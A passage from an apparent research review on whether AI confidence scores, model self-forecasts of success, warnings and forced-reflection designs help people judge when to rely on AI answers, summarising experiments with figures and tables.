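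Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed the labels were reversed and become more stubborn. A simpler explanation is that participants followed the labels. In the reversed set, correct advice was always labeled low-confidence, and participants rejected low-confidence advice. Participants also rated high-confidence advice more useful than low-confidence advice (2.48 compared with 1.87 on a four-point scale), whereas reversing the labels lowered the rating only from 2.21 to 2.09.

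Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels, so some of these differences may come from the puzzles rather than the labels. A cleaner experiment would show everyone the same advice on the same puzzle, but with a high confidence label for some people and a low one for others.

### Do users notice when the scores are off?

A user who noticed that an AI was overconfident could adjust for it, but few people noticed in the city-photograph experiment by Li and colleagues. Another group had an underconfident AI, which was also right 70% of the time but showed an average confidence of 60%. Only 12 of these 42 people recognised that it was underconfident, and the group rejected correct advice more often than people whose AI showed confidence that matched its accuracy.

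These people had little chance of noticing. They practised on ten photographs without learning which answers were right, so they could compare the AI only with their own guesses. Even with full feedback, ten answers would have been too few to judge the AI's accuracy. An AI that is right 80% of the time will get seven or fewer out of ten right about 32% of the time, but 70 or fewer out of 100 right only about 1% of the time. A user therefore needs roughly a hundred marked answers to be reasonably sure of a ten-point gap.

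In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback during practice. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem. The last two columns show how much the AI's advice improved people's accuracy on 30 further photographs.

| AI's average confidence | Noticed, not told | Noticed, told | Accuracy gain, not told | Accuracy gain, told |
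|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 12 of 42 | 32 of 42 | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% (about right) | – | – | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | 11 of 42 | 31 of 42 | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

Telling people about the miscalibration barely improved their results. With the overconfident AI, the rate of misuse fell from 41% to 32%, but the rate of disuse, or rejection of right advice, rose from 73% to 80%. People lost trust in the AI's predictions as well as its scores, although the predictions were as accurate as before. They could have read each score as somewhat lower and still used it to compare answers. People also lost trust in the underconfident AI, even though its answers were better than its scores suggested.

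A company that knows its model's confidence scores are ten points too high should correct them before showing them to users, rather than rely on a note asking users to make the correction themselves.

### What does "85% confident" mean?

An accurate confidence score helps only if people know what it measures. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight AI users, most of whom preferred percentages to words because percentages seemed more exact. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One believed that high confidence meant the AI had already checked its work, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during a single interview.

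These readings call for different behaviour. Someone who takes 85% as the chance that a proof is right should check it if a mistake would be serious. Someone who thinks 85% of the proof is accurate might look for the faulty part. Someone who thinks the AI has verified the proof may not check it at all. A sample of eight young Americans can't establish how common each reading is, but it shows that people can interpret a bare percentage in all of these ways.

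Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least monthly. Most wanted to know when a chatbot was unsure, and 79% wanted this for health questions. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common ways they checked answers, well behind searching online or reading the sources.

In the experiment that followed, 5,151 people each saw one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about caring for a snake plant, calculating an acceleration or taking a blood-pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong, and appeared alone or with one of five displays, which used confidence labels, percentages, sources or hedged language. People rated the accuracy of answers with high-confidence displays at 3.77 out of 5, compared with 3.62 for those with low-confidence displays. Their ratings of right and wrong answers differed by about the same amount, even though one wrong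 answer recommended watering a snake plant every day.

Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of display no longer had a detectable effect on their trust. This counts less against confidence displays than it might seem to, because they are meant to help people who don't yet know whether an answer is right. A display should still affect how much people trust the next answer, since a chatbot that gave 30% confidence to a wrong answer deserves more trust than one that gave it 85%. People who had seen high confidence lost more trust after the reveal, by 0.57 points on average compared with 0.41. However, participants who saw only one answer had no next answer to judge.

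Verbal hedges are even more open to interpretation. Fregosi and colleagues point out that researchers have treated 75% as "high" confidence in one study and "medium" in another. In the earlier example, users should check any answer with less than a 90% chance of being right. If an answer is hedged with "fairly confident", a user who takes that to mean 75% will check it, but one who takes it to mean 95% won't. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people's responses to the different wordings and lengths agreed only moderately, with average correlations between people of 0.34 to 0.55.

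A hedge can also leave it unclear what, if anything, the model doubts. "This should follow from the previous lemma" may mean that the model is unsure, or it may just be how mathematicians write. "I may be wrong about some of this" applies to the whole proof, so the student can't tell which step is doubtful. The wording also may not reflect the model's internal probabilities. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) advises against presenting confident language as a calibrated probability unless someone has validated it for the task.

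Hedges can still improve decisions. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less and got more answers right, apparently because they followed fewer of its wrong answers, though they still followed some. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports that an impersonal statement of uncertainty worked less well.

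### When users and models make the same mistakes

A well-calibrated number that people understand can still fail to improve their decisions. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) showed this in a study of 72 people, who used census data and help from a conventional machine-learning model to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Some participants saw how many times out of ten the model was right on similar cases. The researchers had confirmed that these numbers were accurate.

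People who saw the model's confidence scores followed it more often when its confidence was above 80%. People who didn't see them followed it at about the same rate whatever its confidence. Yet the two groups' final predictions were about equally accurate. When the model was confident, people had usually reached the same prediction themselves, so following it more often helped little. When the model was unsure, the case was hard for people too, and their own judgement was no better than the model's.

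Overruling an AI improves accuracy only when the user's own answer is more likely to be right. Suppose an AI is right on 95% of the 50 cases where its confidence is high and on 60% of the 50 where it is low. Two users, Maya and Tom, both follow it when its confidence is high and rely on themselves when it is low. On their own, they are equally accurate overall, but Maya struggles with the same cases as the AI, while Tom has information about the hard cases that the AI lacks. Tom is therefore more likely to gain accuracy by overruling it.

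| | AI alone | Maya alone | Tom alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-confidence cases right | 95% | 85% | 62% |
| Low-confidence cases right | 60% | 52% | 75% |
| All cases right | 77.5% | 68.5% | 68.5% |
| Right when following the AI only at high confidence | – | 73.5% | 85% |

Maya would do better to follow the AI every time, scoring 77.5%. Using the display in the same way lowers her score by four points and raises Tom's by seven and a half. Zhang and colleagues tried to create users like Tom by telling some participants the marital status of the person in each case, which the model didn't know, but this didn't help enough to change the result. With only nine participants in each version of the experiment, they could also have missed a modest improvement.

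People don't always know whether they are in Maya's position or Tom's. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were told that an AI had been right about 76% of the time, but after seeing its advice they got about half of their answers right. The more confident they were in their own answer, the less likely they were to adopt a conflicting one from the AI. That is reasonable if their confidence is well founded, but users who overrate their own answers can misuse even a perfect confidence display.

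Low confidence is more useful to someone like Maya if it prompts her to consult a source or a colleague instead of trusting her own guess. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, along with links and a search tool so they could consult sources. The AI's answers, half of them wrong, came with either no uncertainty display, one score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or highlighting of uncertain words.

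None of the displays improved accuracy, which was 66% without a display and between 62% and 65% with one, a difference that could be due to chance. Highlighting uncertain words made people agree with the AI *more* often (73% of the time, compared with 67%). People who saw a score for each step clicked on far fewer links and searched the web less, perhaps because examining the scores felt like checking the answer.

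The uncertainty estimates came from GPT-4o mini, and the researchers deliberately didn't select them for quality, since current methods are often overconfident. So it is unclear whether people misused good information or the displays gave them little useful information. The questions were also hard enough that a participant who described carefully checking the answers online got only half of them right.

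### Measuring decisions and their costs

Much of the research on confidence displays measures how people feel about them. In *Highlight All the Phrases* (2025), people preferred and trusted a design that coloured every phrase by how likely it was to be factual. But neither higher nor lower trust is an improvement in itself. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), information about AI's risks reduced trust among 500 people considering health questions, but didn't make them more confident about when to rely on AI.

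A person can have the right level of trust overall and still make costly decisions. In the checking example, the user who picked 40 answers at random to check paid more than twice as much as the one who used display B to pick them, yet both might give the AI the same trust rating.

A decisive test would have people accept, check or reject a current model's answers in their actual work. The tasks would range from routine to near the limit of the model's capability, and the researchers would know which answers were right. Checking would take real time, and participants would lose money for errors they missed. The experiment with pilots in icing conditions came close to this, because it counted stalls instead of asking pilots about trust.

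An experiment could show one group the model's actual confidence scores, a second group only its average accuracy, and a third group the actual scores shuffled at random among the answers. If people with the real scores did no better than people with the shuffled ones, the scores would either be affecting people's decisions without helping them judge which answers are right, or not affecting their decisions at all.

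The test would need to run for weeks, with hundreds of answers per person, since ten or twenty are too few to learn how often a model is right when it reports 85% confidence. Participants would get feedback as they do at work, when they check an answer or when an error causes trouble later. Partway through, the researchers could switch to a model whose scores were ten points too high and measure how much worse people's decisions became before they adapted.

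The researchers could then compare each person's costs with those of a perfectly rational user who saw the same display, much as Guo, Wu and colleagues propose for measuring reliance. This would show whether the display gave a poor signal or people used a good signal poorly. In the checking example, people with display B would be getting half of its value if their average cost was 1,700. If it was more than 2,000, they would be better off without the display.

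## Can people or models tell in advance where a model will fail?

Users see a confidence display only when they get the answer. By then they may have waited an hour or let an agent (a model that carries out a series of actions by itself) change their files. A forecast made beforehand would help them decide whether to give the model the task. Time horizons and statistical predictors can provide one, but most users can only rely on their own sense of what the model is good at or ask the model itself.

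### How people infer one ability from another

People learn mathematics in roughly the same order, so it is safe to assume that someone who can prove a difficult theorem can also add fractions. A model's strengths needn't follow that order, because it learns from a huge mixture of text and from rewards on tasks its developers chose. A mathematics student who sees a model prove a hard theorem may therefore be too quick to assume that it can handle basic topics.

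Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people use a model's answer to one question to predict whether it will answer another correctly. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how a model had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks.

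For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimate. A small language model trained on these judgements could predict from the two questions whether a person would revise, with an AUROC of 0.81. It predicted that people would revise 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. For example, the predictor expected people to doubt a model's ability in chemistry after it failed a basic question about colour, but expected a correct answer to do little to reassure them.

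If a person answers one question correctly, it is sensible to expect them to answer an easier or similar one correctly too, but this inference can fail with a model. After seeing Llama 2, an open model from 2023, correctly work out an economic quantity, people became more confident that it could do a basic sum, which it got wrong. After seeing it correctly track football players who were swapping positions, they also became more confident that it could solve an almost identical puzzle, which it failed.

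Vafa and colleagues show that a better model can leave its user worse off. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and a second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user has ten questions of each kind. They give the first model only the arithmetic questions and get ten right answers. When they see the second model succeed at multivariable calculus, they assume it can also do single-variable calculus, which is easier, and give it all 30 questions. They get 20 right answers and ten wrong ones they weren't expecting. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, the user was better off with the weaker model.

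The evidence that this happens with real models is weaker. Of eight models, GPT-4 best matched people's expectations when right and wrong answers mattered equally, and matched them worst when an error mattered 99 times as much. But in the second case it scored only slightly below the best model (0.379 versus 0.392), and the expectations came from the small predictive model. The results suggest that GPT-4's extra ability didn't make its errors easier to foresee, but they don't establish that it made them harder to foresee.

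Other studies suggest that people think of an AI as they would of a person. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after they had seen evidence to the contrary. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted GPT-4o's choices in a series of decisions. On average, their predictions were closer to other people's choices than to GPT-4o's.

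### Easy tasks and convincing failures

A cautious user might give a model only tasks that look easy. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested whether this is safe. They gave 32 models, up to GPT-4, questions on addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical tasks such as reformatting data. They rated each question's difficulty from 0 to 100, based on how likely people thought an average person was to fail it.

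Models failed more often on questions that people considered harder, but they still made mistakes at almost every level of difficulty, however easy. A model that could add 50-digit numbers might still fail at "Add 3913 and 92". Most of GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 came on questions of medium or high difficulty. The later models declined to answer much less often than the earliest ones, and they weren't much more likely to decline hard questions than easy ones.

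People then judged whether the models' answers were correct. They caught enough errors to make the answers safe to use only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where checking is simple. They recognised when questions were hard but still accepted many wrong answers to them.

Specialists can misjudge a model in their own field too. In a 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, about half of the 758 participating Boston Consulting Group consultants worked on 18 product-development tasks that suited GPT-4. Those with access to the model completed about 12% more tasks, worked faster and produced better answers than those without it.

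The other half had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The right answer depended on details in the interview notes, although the spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed. GPT-4 would reach the wrong conclusion if a consultant simply pasted in the instructions, the data and the interviews.

| Consultants' help | Right recommendation | Average time | Coherence score |
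|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and an overview of how to use it | 60.0% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

Consultants with GPT-4 finished sooner and wrote more coherent recommendations, but more of theirs were wrong. Some also got an overview of how to write good prompts, which evidently didn't teach them where GPT-4 would fail. The overview may even have made them rely on GPT-4 more, though the difference between GPT-4 users with and without the overview could be due to chance.

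The experiment doesn't show how often consultants meet such tasks, because the researchers designed this one so that GPT-4 would fail. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, wrote in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, that the task wasn't easy to design. They had to use the AI's blind spots to get an answer that was "wrong, but convincing".

### What still holds for current models

The specific mistakes in these three studies have little bearing on models that can now prove research-level theorems. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues also left out models that use tools or sophisticated reasoning, which they said might behave differently. METR's results suggest that very short software tasks are now a safe zone. A safe zone is harder to find in office work, where Mertens and colleagues found that models often did no better on short tasks than on long ones.

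Models' abilities are still uneven. In METR's evaluation, the models didn't produce any useful designs for a test of AI, though most people would expect at least one from an engineer who can finish a 27-hour task.

A success can also be weak evidence that a model will succeed at the same task again. *Beyond accuracy*, a study of models as tools for automating medical assessment, ran twelve models three times each. Several were flawless on one run and failed outright on another. Most of the models were highly accurate whenever they completed the job, but some runs didn't complete it. These incomplete runs may explain the apparent conflict with METR's software results, where repeated attempts at a task usually had the same outcome. A user who tries a model once on a sample document wouldn't discover that it sometimes fails to finish.

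### Do beliefs carry over from one task to the next?

One chatbot now does work that used to require several programs, so users can easily apply what they learn about it on one task to another. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested this with 240 Americans in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. Each used the same AI assistant to judge whether sentences were grammatical, plan a day trip and answer questions about pictures. A script made the assistant right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures.

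Participants did ten rounds of each task, with the tasks in random order. In each round they either answered themselves or let the AI answer, and then saw the right answer. They also kept estimating how likely the AI was to be right in the next round.

People's beliefs about the AI carried over from one task to the next. Those who finished one task with an estimate ten points higher than others started the next about three to four points higher. Some of this may reflect people who give everything high ratings. But the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task also predicted people's starting estimates in an analysis that left out their earlier beliefs. A general tendency to be optimistic can't explain that, because the task order was random.

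Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over between tasks as irrational because the tasks are unrelated, which seems too strict. Someone who knows little about an assistant has some reason to expect one that is good at one task to be good at others, and stronger models do tend to be better at many tasks. The experiment can't show how much carry-over would be right for real models, because the researchers chose the accuracies. For the mathematics student, the greater danger is probably carry-over between tasks that look alike, such as two proofs, because people revise their beliefs most when they see a connection.

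People also learned slowly within each task, revising their estimates by about half as much as they should have by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. Suppose someone expects the AI to be right 80% of the time, as firmly as if they had seen it get eight out of ten answers right. They then see it get three out of ten grammar questions right. That makes the equivalent of 11 right answers out of 20, so their estimate should fall to 55%. If they revise it by only half as much, they will still expect an AI that is right 30% of the time to be right about 67% of the time.

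These estimates mattered because people let the AI answer more often when they believed it was accurate, and less often when they were confident in themselves. Participants had an advantage over most users because they saw the right answer after every round.

### Asking the model before it starts

A model might predict its own failures better than its users do. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) measured in-advance confidence, which is a model's estimate of its chance of success before it attempts a task. They showed models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families 1,140 short programming tasks and asked for the chance of solving each in one attempt, warning that a failure could be very costly. Separately, they had the models attempt the tasks.

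Every model predicted more successes than it achieved. Most still did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

The newest models tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers turned off reasoning in all the reasoning models. With reasoning on, a model could have solved the task in its hidden trace before giving its "forecast". This was a fair way to test confidence in advance, but people normally use these models with reasoning on.

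The researchers then tied the forecasts to money by offering each model nine programming contracts in a row, paying $1 for a correct program and charging $1 for an incorrect one. The model could decline any contract, and it learned the result of each one it accepted. On average, half the contracts were for tasks the model could do. A model that accepted or declined every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while one that predicted its results perfectly would earn $4.50.

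On nearly all of these tasks, the models tested had either all succeeded or all failed, so success should have been easier to predict than on borderline tasks. The instructions also told the models to treat a failed contract as a sign of overconfidence. Yet after eight contracts, every model still predicted success more than half the time. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective, and by the fifth contract it was accepting about half of them. Its profits rose, but its AUROC did not.

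A model can earn more without getting better at distinguishing tasks it will succeed at from tasks it will fail. For example, a model might give half the contracts a 90% chance of success and the other half 70%, and accept any contract it rates at 70% or above. If it would actually succeed on 65% of the first half and 35% of the second, it accepts everything and earns nothing on average. If its failures then lead it to lower both estimates by five points, it accepts only the first half and earns an average of 15 cents per contract offered. Its AUROC is 0.65 both before and after the change, and its estimates are still far too high.

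Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' choices were approximately rational given their inflated estimates. A contract with an 80% chance of success would earn 60 cents on average, so accepting it is reasonable for a model that estimates 80%. The error is in the estimate, because at the true 50% chance the contract would earn nothing on average.

To test for rationality, they looked at each level of winnings $w$ for the confidence threshold $p_T$ that best separated the contracts a model accepted from those it declined. At the threshold, a rational agent would be indifferent between accepting and declining, so

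$$p_T\,u(w+1) + (1-p_T)\,u(w-1) = u(w),$$

where $u(w)$ is how much the agent values having $w$ dollars. The models kept to their thresholds quite consistently. The thresholds also implied that the models were risk-averse, meaning that they would turn down some bets that were slightly in their favour.

The researchers also count it as a sign of rationality that the models valued more money above less. But that follows automatically from the equation, which can be rearranged as

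$$u(w+1) - u(w) = \frac{1-p_T}{p_T}\,\bigl[u(w) - u(w-1)\bigr].$$

For any threshold between 0 and 1, if one extra dollar has positive value, so does the next. The main finding is that the models' decisions closely followed their stated confidence, which is encouraging because it suggests that better estimates would lead to better decisions.

### Does doing the work improve the forecast?

Barkan and colleagues expected models to get better at predicting whether they would solve a problem as they worked on it, as people usually do. They had ten models fix bugs in real software, on 499 tasks that required many steps. After each step, they asked the model for a new estimate of whether it would succeed.

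The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would eventually solve, which at first made their estimates more informative, but it then slowly rose on tasks they would fail too. Most of the OpenAI models became somewhat better at telling successes from failures. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. Some models used reasoning this time, but they did no better than the rest.

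In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three newer models on 100 harder software tasks. One agent did the work and another, running on the same model, estimated the chance of success. In one version, the second agent made its estimate before the attempt and could read the existing code but not run it. In another, it made its estimate afterwards and could also read the finished solution. In a third, it was told to look for bugs in the solution before making its estimate.

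| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| *Average predicted success* | | | |
| Before the attempt | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| After reading the solution | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| *AUROC* | | | |
| Before the attempt | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| After reading the solution | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| After looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

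All three models' estimates had a higher AUROC before the attempt than after reading the solution. The differences could easily be due to chance. With only 100 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for GPT's 0.62 ran from 0.50 to 0.75. Still, reading the solution didn't clearly help, which is surprising. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution draws attention away from what makes the task hard. In one case, an agent gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because the fix depended on an exact setting name it couldn't look up. The estimate made after reading a tidy solution was 82%, but the solution failed.

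Even the better forecasts were weak. Suppose GPT would solve 35 of a user's 100 tasks, and the user hands over only the 50 with the highest confidence. With an AUROC of 0.62, GPT would solve about 43% of those, compared with 27% of the rest, so the user would still have to check everything. This estimate assumes that confidence follows bell curves of equal width for successes and failures.

Estimates made partway through a task were no better. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, which was below its actual success rate. Its confidence fell slightly more on tasks it went on to solve, so a user who stopped the agent whenever its confidence dropped would have ended some runs that would have succeeded.

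Barkan and colleagues saw the opposite in the Claude Sonnet models, whose confidence rose. The two studies used different models and tasks, but they also asked different questions. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a second agent to look for signs of confusion in the first one's progress. A model's estimate may therefore depend heavily on how someone asks for it.

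### Why looking for bugs helps

Asking an agent to look for bugs gave the least overconfident estimates for all three models. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of working because it looked reasonable, but the fix failed. The bug-hunting reviewer had given it a 25% chance after following the data further through the program and finding a later step that would drop the data.

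For GPT, looking for bugs improved calibration but not discrimination. Its estimates fell by 11 points on solutions that worked and 12 on those that didn't, so the gap between them barely changed. Anyone with a record of GPT's past results could correct its estimates without the extra review, which cost 52 cents per task compared with 23 for an ordinary one. When the researchers made such a correction, the calibration error fell to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for bug-hunting. (Predicting 35% every time would also give an error near zero.)

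For the other two models, looking for bugs seemed to provide new information. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on failed solutions and 5 on successful ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. These differences could also be due to chance, but we would expect them if the agents were finding real faults. A user can look at the estimate and also check the specific faults.

The overconfidence does not seem to come simply from models favouring their own work. Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini judge their own and each other's solutions to 25 tasks. Both models rated GPT's solutions higher than Gemini's, and both were overconfident about all of them.

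### Overconfidence in newer models

Models have improved so much since these tests that the success rates in the table are out of date. Higher success rates alone could make the overconfidence disappear. If a newer model solved 75% of the same 100 tasks and still predicted 73% on average, it would look well calibrated, even if it were no better at telling which tasks it would fail. A fair test has to use tasks that the new model solves about half the time.

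Anthropic's comparison of Claude Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5 suggested that newer models aren't necessarily better at predicting where they will fail. But that comparison used factual questions, and a model may be better or worse at predicting whether it can finish a long task.

### Scoring people and models on the same forecasts

None of these studies had people and models predict the outcomes of the same attempts. Barkan and colleagues cite an experiment by Trent Cash and others in which models predicted their own scores on trivia and drawing-recognition questions about as well as, or better than, people predicted theirs. But the experiment didn't compare how well people and models predict the model's success, which is what a user needs to know when deciding whether to hand over a task.

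An experiment could settle this question with new, unpublished tasks of many kinds, ranging from those a current model almost always completes to those it almost never does. Before the model attempted each task, regular users, specialists in the subject and the model itself would each estimate its chance of success. The researchers would then run the model several times on each task and compute each forecaster's Brier score. They would also score a simple baseline, the model's past success rate on tasks of that kind and length.

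The AUROC should come from comparing tasks of similar length. Otherwise a forecaster could do well just by noticing which tasks are longer, which a user can already see. The experiment would also need many more than 100 tasks. The width of a confidence interval shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so narrowing GPT's interval to about 0.03 either side would take roughly 1,700 tasks.

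To see what people learn, the researchers could show half of them the results after each batch of tasks, then switch everyone to a newer model. If the people who saw results forecast better than the others only before the switch, they would have learned weaknesses specific to the old model and would have to start again with each release. If they kept their advantage, they would have learned something more general about which tasks are hard for models.

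If the model's forecasts are more accurate than both the users' forecasts and the baseline, products should show the model's forecasts before the work begins. If the baseline is the most accurate, a table of past success rates would be more useful than forecasts from users or the model.

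## Do warnings, incentives and required checks reduce overtrust?

To reduce overtrust, companies can print warnings under the chat box, employers can reward accuracy, and designers can make people stop or check before they continue. A good remedy makes people reject more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. General suspicion doesn't do this, because if an AI is right 90% of the time and people doubt everything it writes a little more, nine in ten of the extra answers they reject will be right.

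### AI advice and "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) describes five experiments in which 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always say that they didn't know. Some could also get AI advice, which was nearly always wrong.

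In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. In a later experiment that also measured confidence, people who could consult the AI were more confident than those who couldn't (an average of 76 versus 30 out of 100) but got fewer questions right (10% versus 28%).

To encourage care, the researchers then paid some people 10 cents for a right answer and deducted 10 cents for a wrong one, while "I don't know" cost nothing. The table shows the results when every question came with a reminder of these terms. The last column is calculated by subtraction.

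| | "I don't know" | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| No AI, payment | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI on request, no payment | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| AI on request, payment | 8% | 16% | 76% |

Payment made people with access to the AI somewhat more careful. They asked for its advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and they gave more right answers. But at these rates they would still lose about 36 cents over six questions, while people without the AI would lose 3 cents and someone who always said "I don't know" would lose nothing.

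In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in search results. Payment raised the share of right answers from 7% to 14%, so some people were willing to overrule advice on the screen. The researchers didn't record whether these people looked the answer up.

Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that the AI would get wrong, so that nobody could explain the loss of doubt as sensible use of a reliable tool. The experiments therefore can't show whether payment would make people reject correct advice. The participants may still have been reasonable, because they had no reason to suspect that the researchers had picked the questions to defeat the AI. GPT-5.5 and two other recent models all failed on one of the six questions but were often right on the others, so someone used to such models could fairly expect good advice.

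Judging a single decision by its outcome can be unfair, as it would be to the user in the checking example who sensibly accepted three wrong answers. But outcomes over many answers show whether a remedy helps people tell right answers from wrong ones.

People who recognise that an AI's answer is wrong must still rely on their own answer, which may also be wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of Avery, who is right 80% of the time alone, and Blake, who is right 50% of the time. Both use an AI that is right only 10% of the time, and they accept all of its right answers and reject all of its wrong ones. Avery still ends up with 82% right answers and Blake with 55%.

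### Disclaimers and warnings

The easiest remedy is a warning that the AI can be wrong. In an online experiment in Germany, 508 people read a chatbot's answers about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Some of them first saw a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy participants found the chatbot or how credible they found its answers. Many participants didn't remember what they had read about the data sources, but excluding these people from the analysis didn't change the result.

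All of the chatbot's answers were correct, so a disclaimer that lowered trust in them would have done harm. The experiment shows that the disclaimer didn't cause needless doubt, but not whether it would have helped with wrong answers.

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, tested a warning on both true and false answers. They had GPT-3.5 write a true, a subtly false and a blatantly false answer to each of 54 questions. For the colour of the sun seen from space, the answers were white, pale violet and neon green. Each of 419 people rated the accuracy of 18 answers from 1 to 5. About half of them saw a warning with every answer saying that it might contain inaccurate information.

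| Answer | Average rating, no warning | Average rating, warning |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Subtly false | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Blatantly false | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning lowered ratings of false answers without changing ratings of true ones, as a remedy should, but the effect was small. People who saw the warning still rated subtly false answers above the middle of the scale, and they were about as willing to share what they read as people who didn't see it. The warning may have worked partly because participants were asked directly about accuracy and so were already looking for errors. Few users have accuracy in mind when they read a chatbot's reply.

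A more specific warning explains how a system fails. In the skin-lesion experiment by Ventura and colleagues, one group learned beforehand that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of a lesion could greatly change the AI's prediction. Other groups saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident ones, both or none. The researchers compared people's trust in the predictions with six measures of how good the predictions were. Compared with seeing no examples, learning about the limitation significantly changed how closely trust matched prediction quality on three of the six measures. Whether the examples showed confident or unconfident predictions made no detectable difference.

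Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than what they learned in the introduction. The set of 15 cases explained about 31% of the variation in how closely trust matched performance, and the introduction added about 3%. But part of that 31% comes from differences in the AI's accuracy between sets. Someone who gave every prediction a trust rating of 70% would match the AI's accuracy on one set and not on another, without having learned anything. The set and the introduction explained much closer shares of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, at 6.4% and 5.4%. The ratings also can't show whether anyone would have rejected more wrong predictions.

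### Making people think first

Warnings let people carry on as before. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three designs that interrupt them. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. One design required people to give their own answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and the third showed it only when they clicked.

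As a group, these designs made people follow fewer wrong suggestions than designs that showed the suggestion and an explanation at once. People still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have chosen better alone. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a company that cares about user satisfaction has a reason to avoid those designs. The designs helped people who enjoy demanding thinking more than people who don't.

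Designs meant to reduce overtrust look less effective when we also count how often people follow the AI's correct suggestions. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, point out that these designs made people follow fewer of them. Some of the reduction in overtrust therefore came from people relying on the AI less in general.

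More recent experiments show that people still overtrust AI a lot even when they answer before seeing its advice. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had graduates answer school science questions and doctors diagnose patients from lists of symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants gave their own answer, saw advice from a simulated AI, gave a final answer and learned the correct answer. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

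When doctors had first chosen a different diagnosis from the AI's, those with high trust in the AI switched to its wrong diagnoses 26% of the time, compared with 8% when trust was lower. In these cases, doctors with low trust rejected the AI's correct diagnoses 68% of the time, compared with 40% otherwise.

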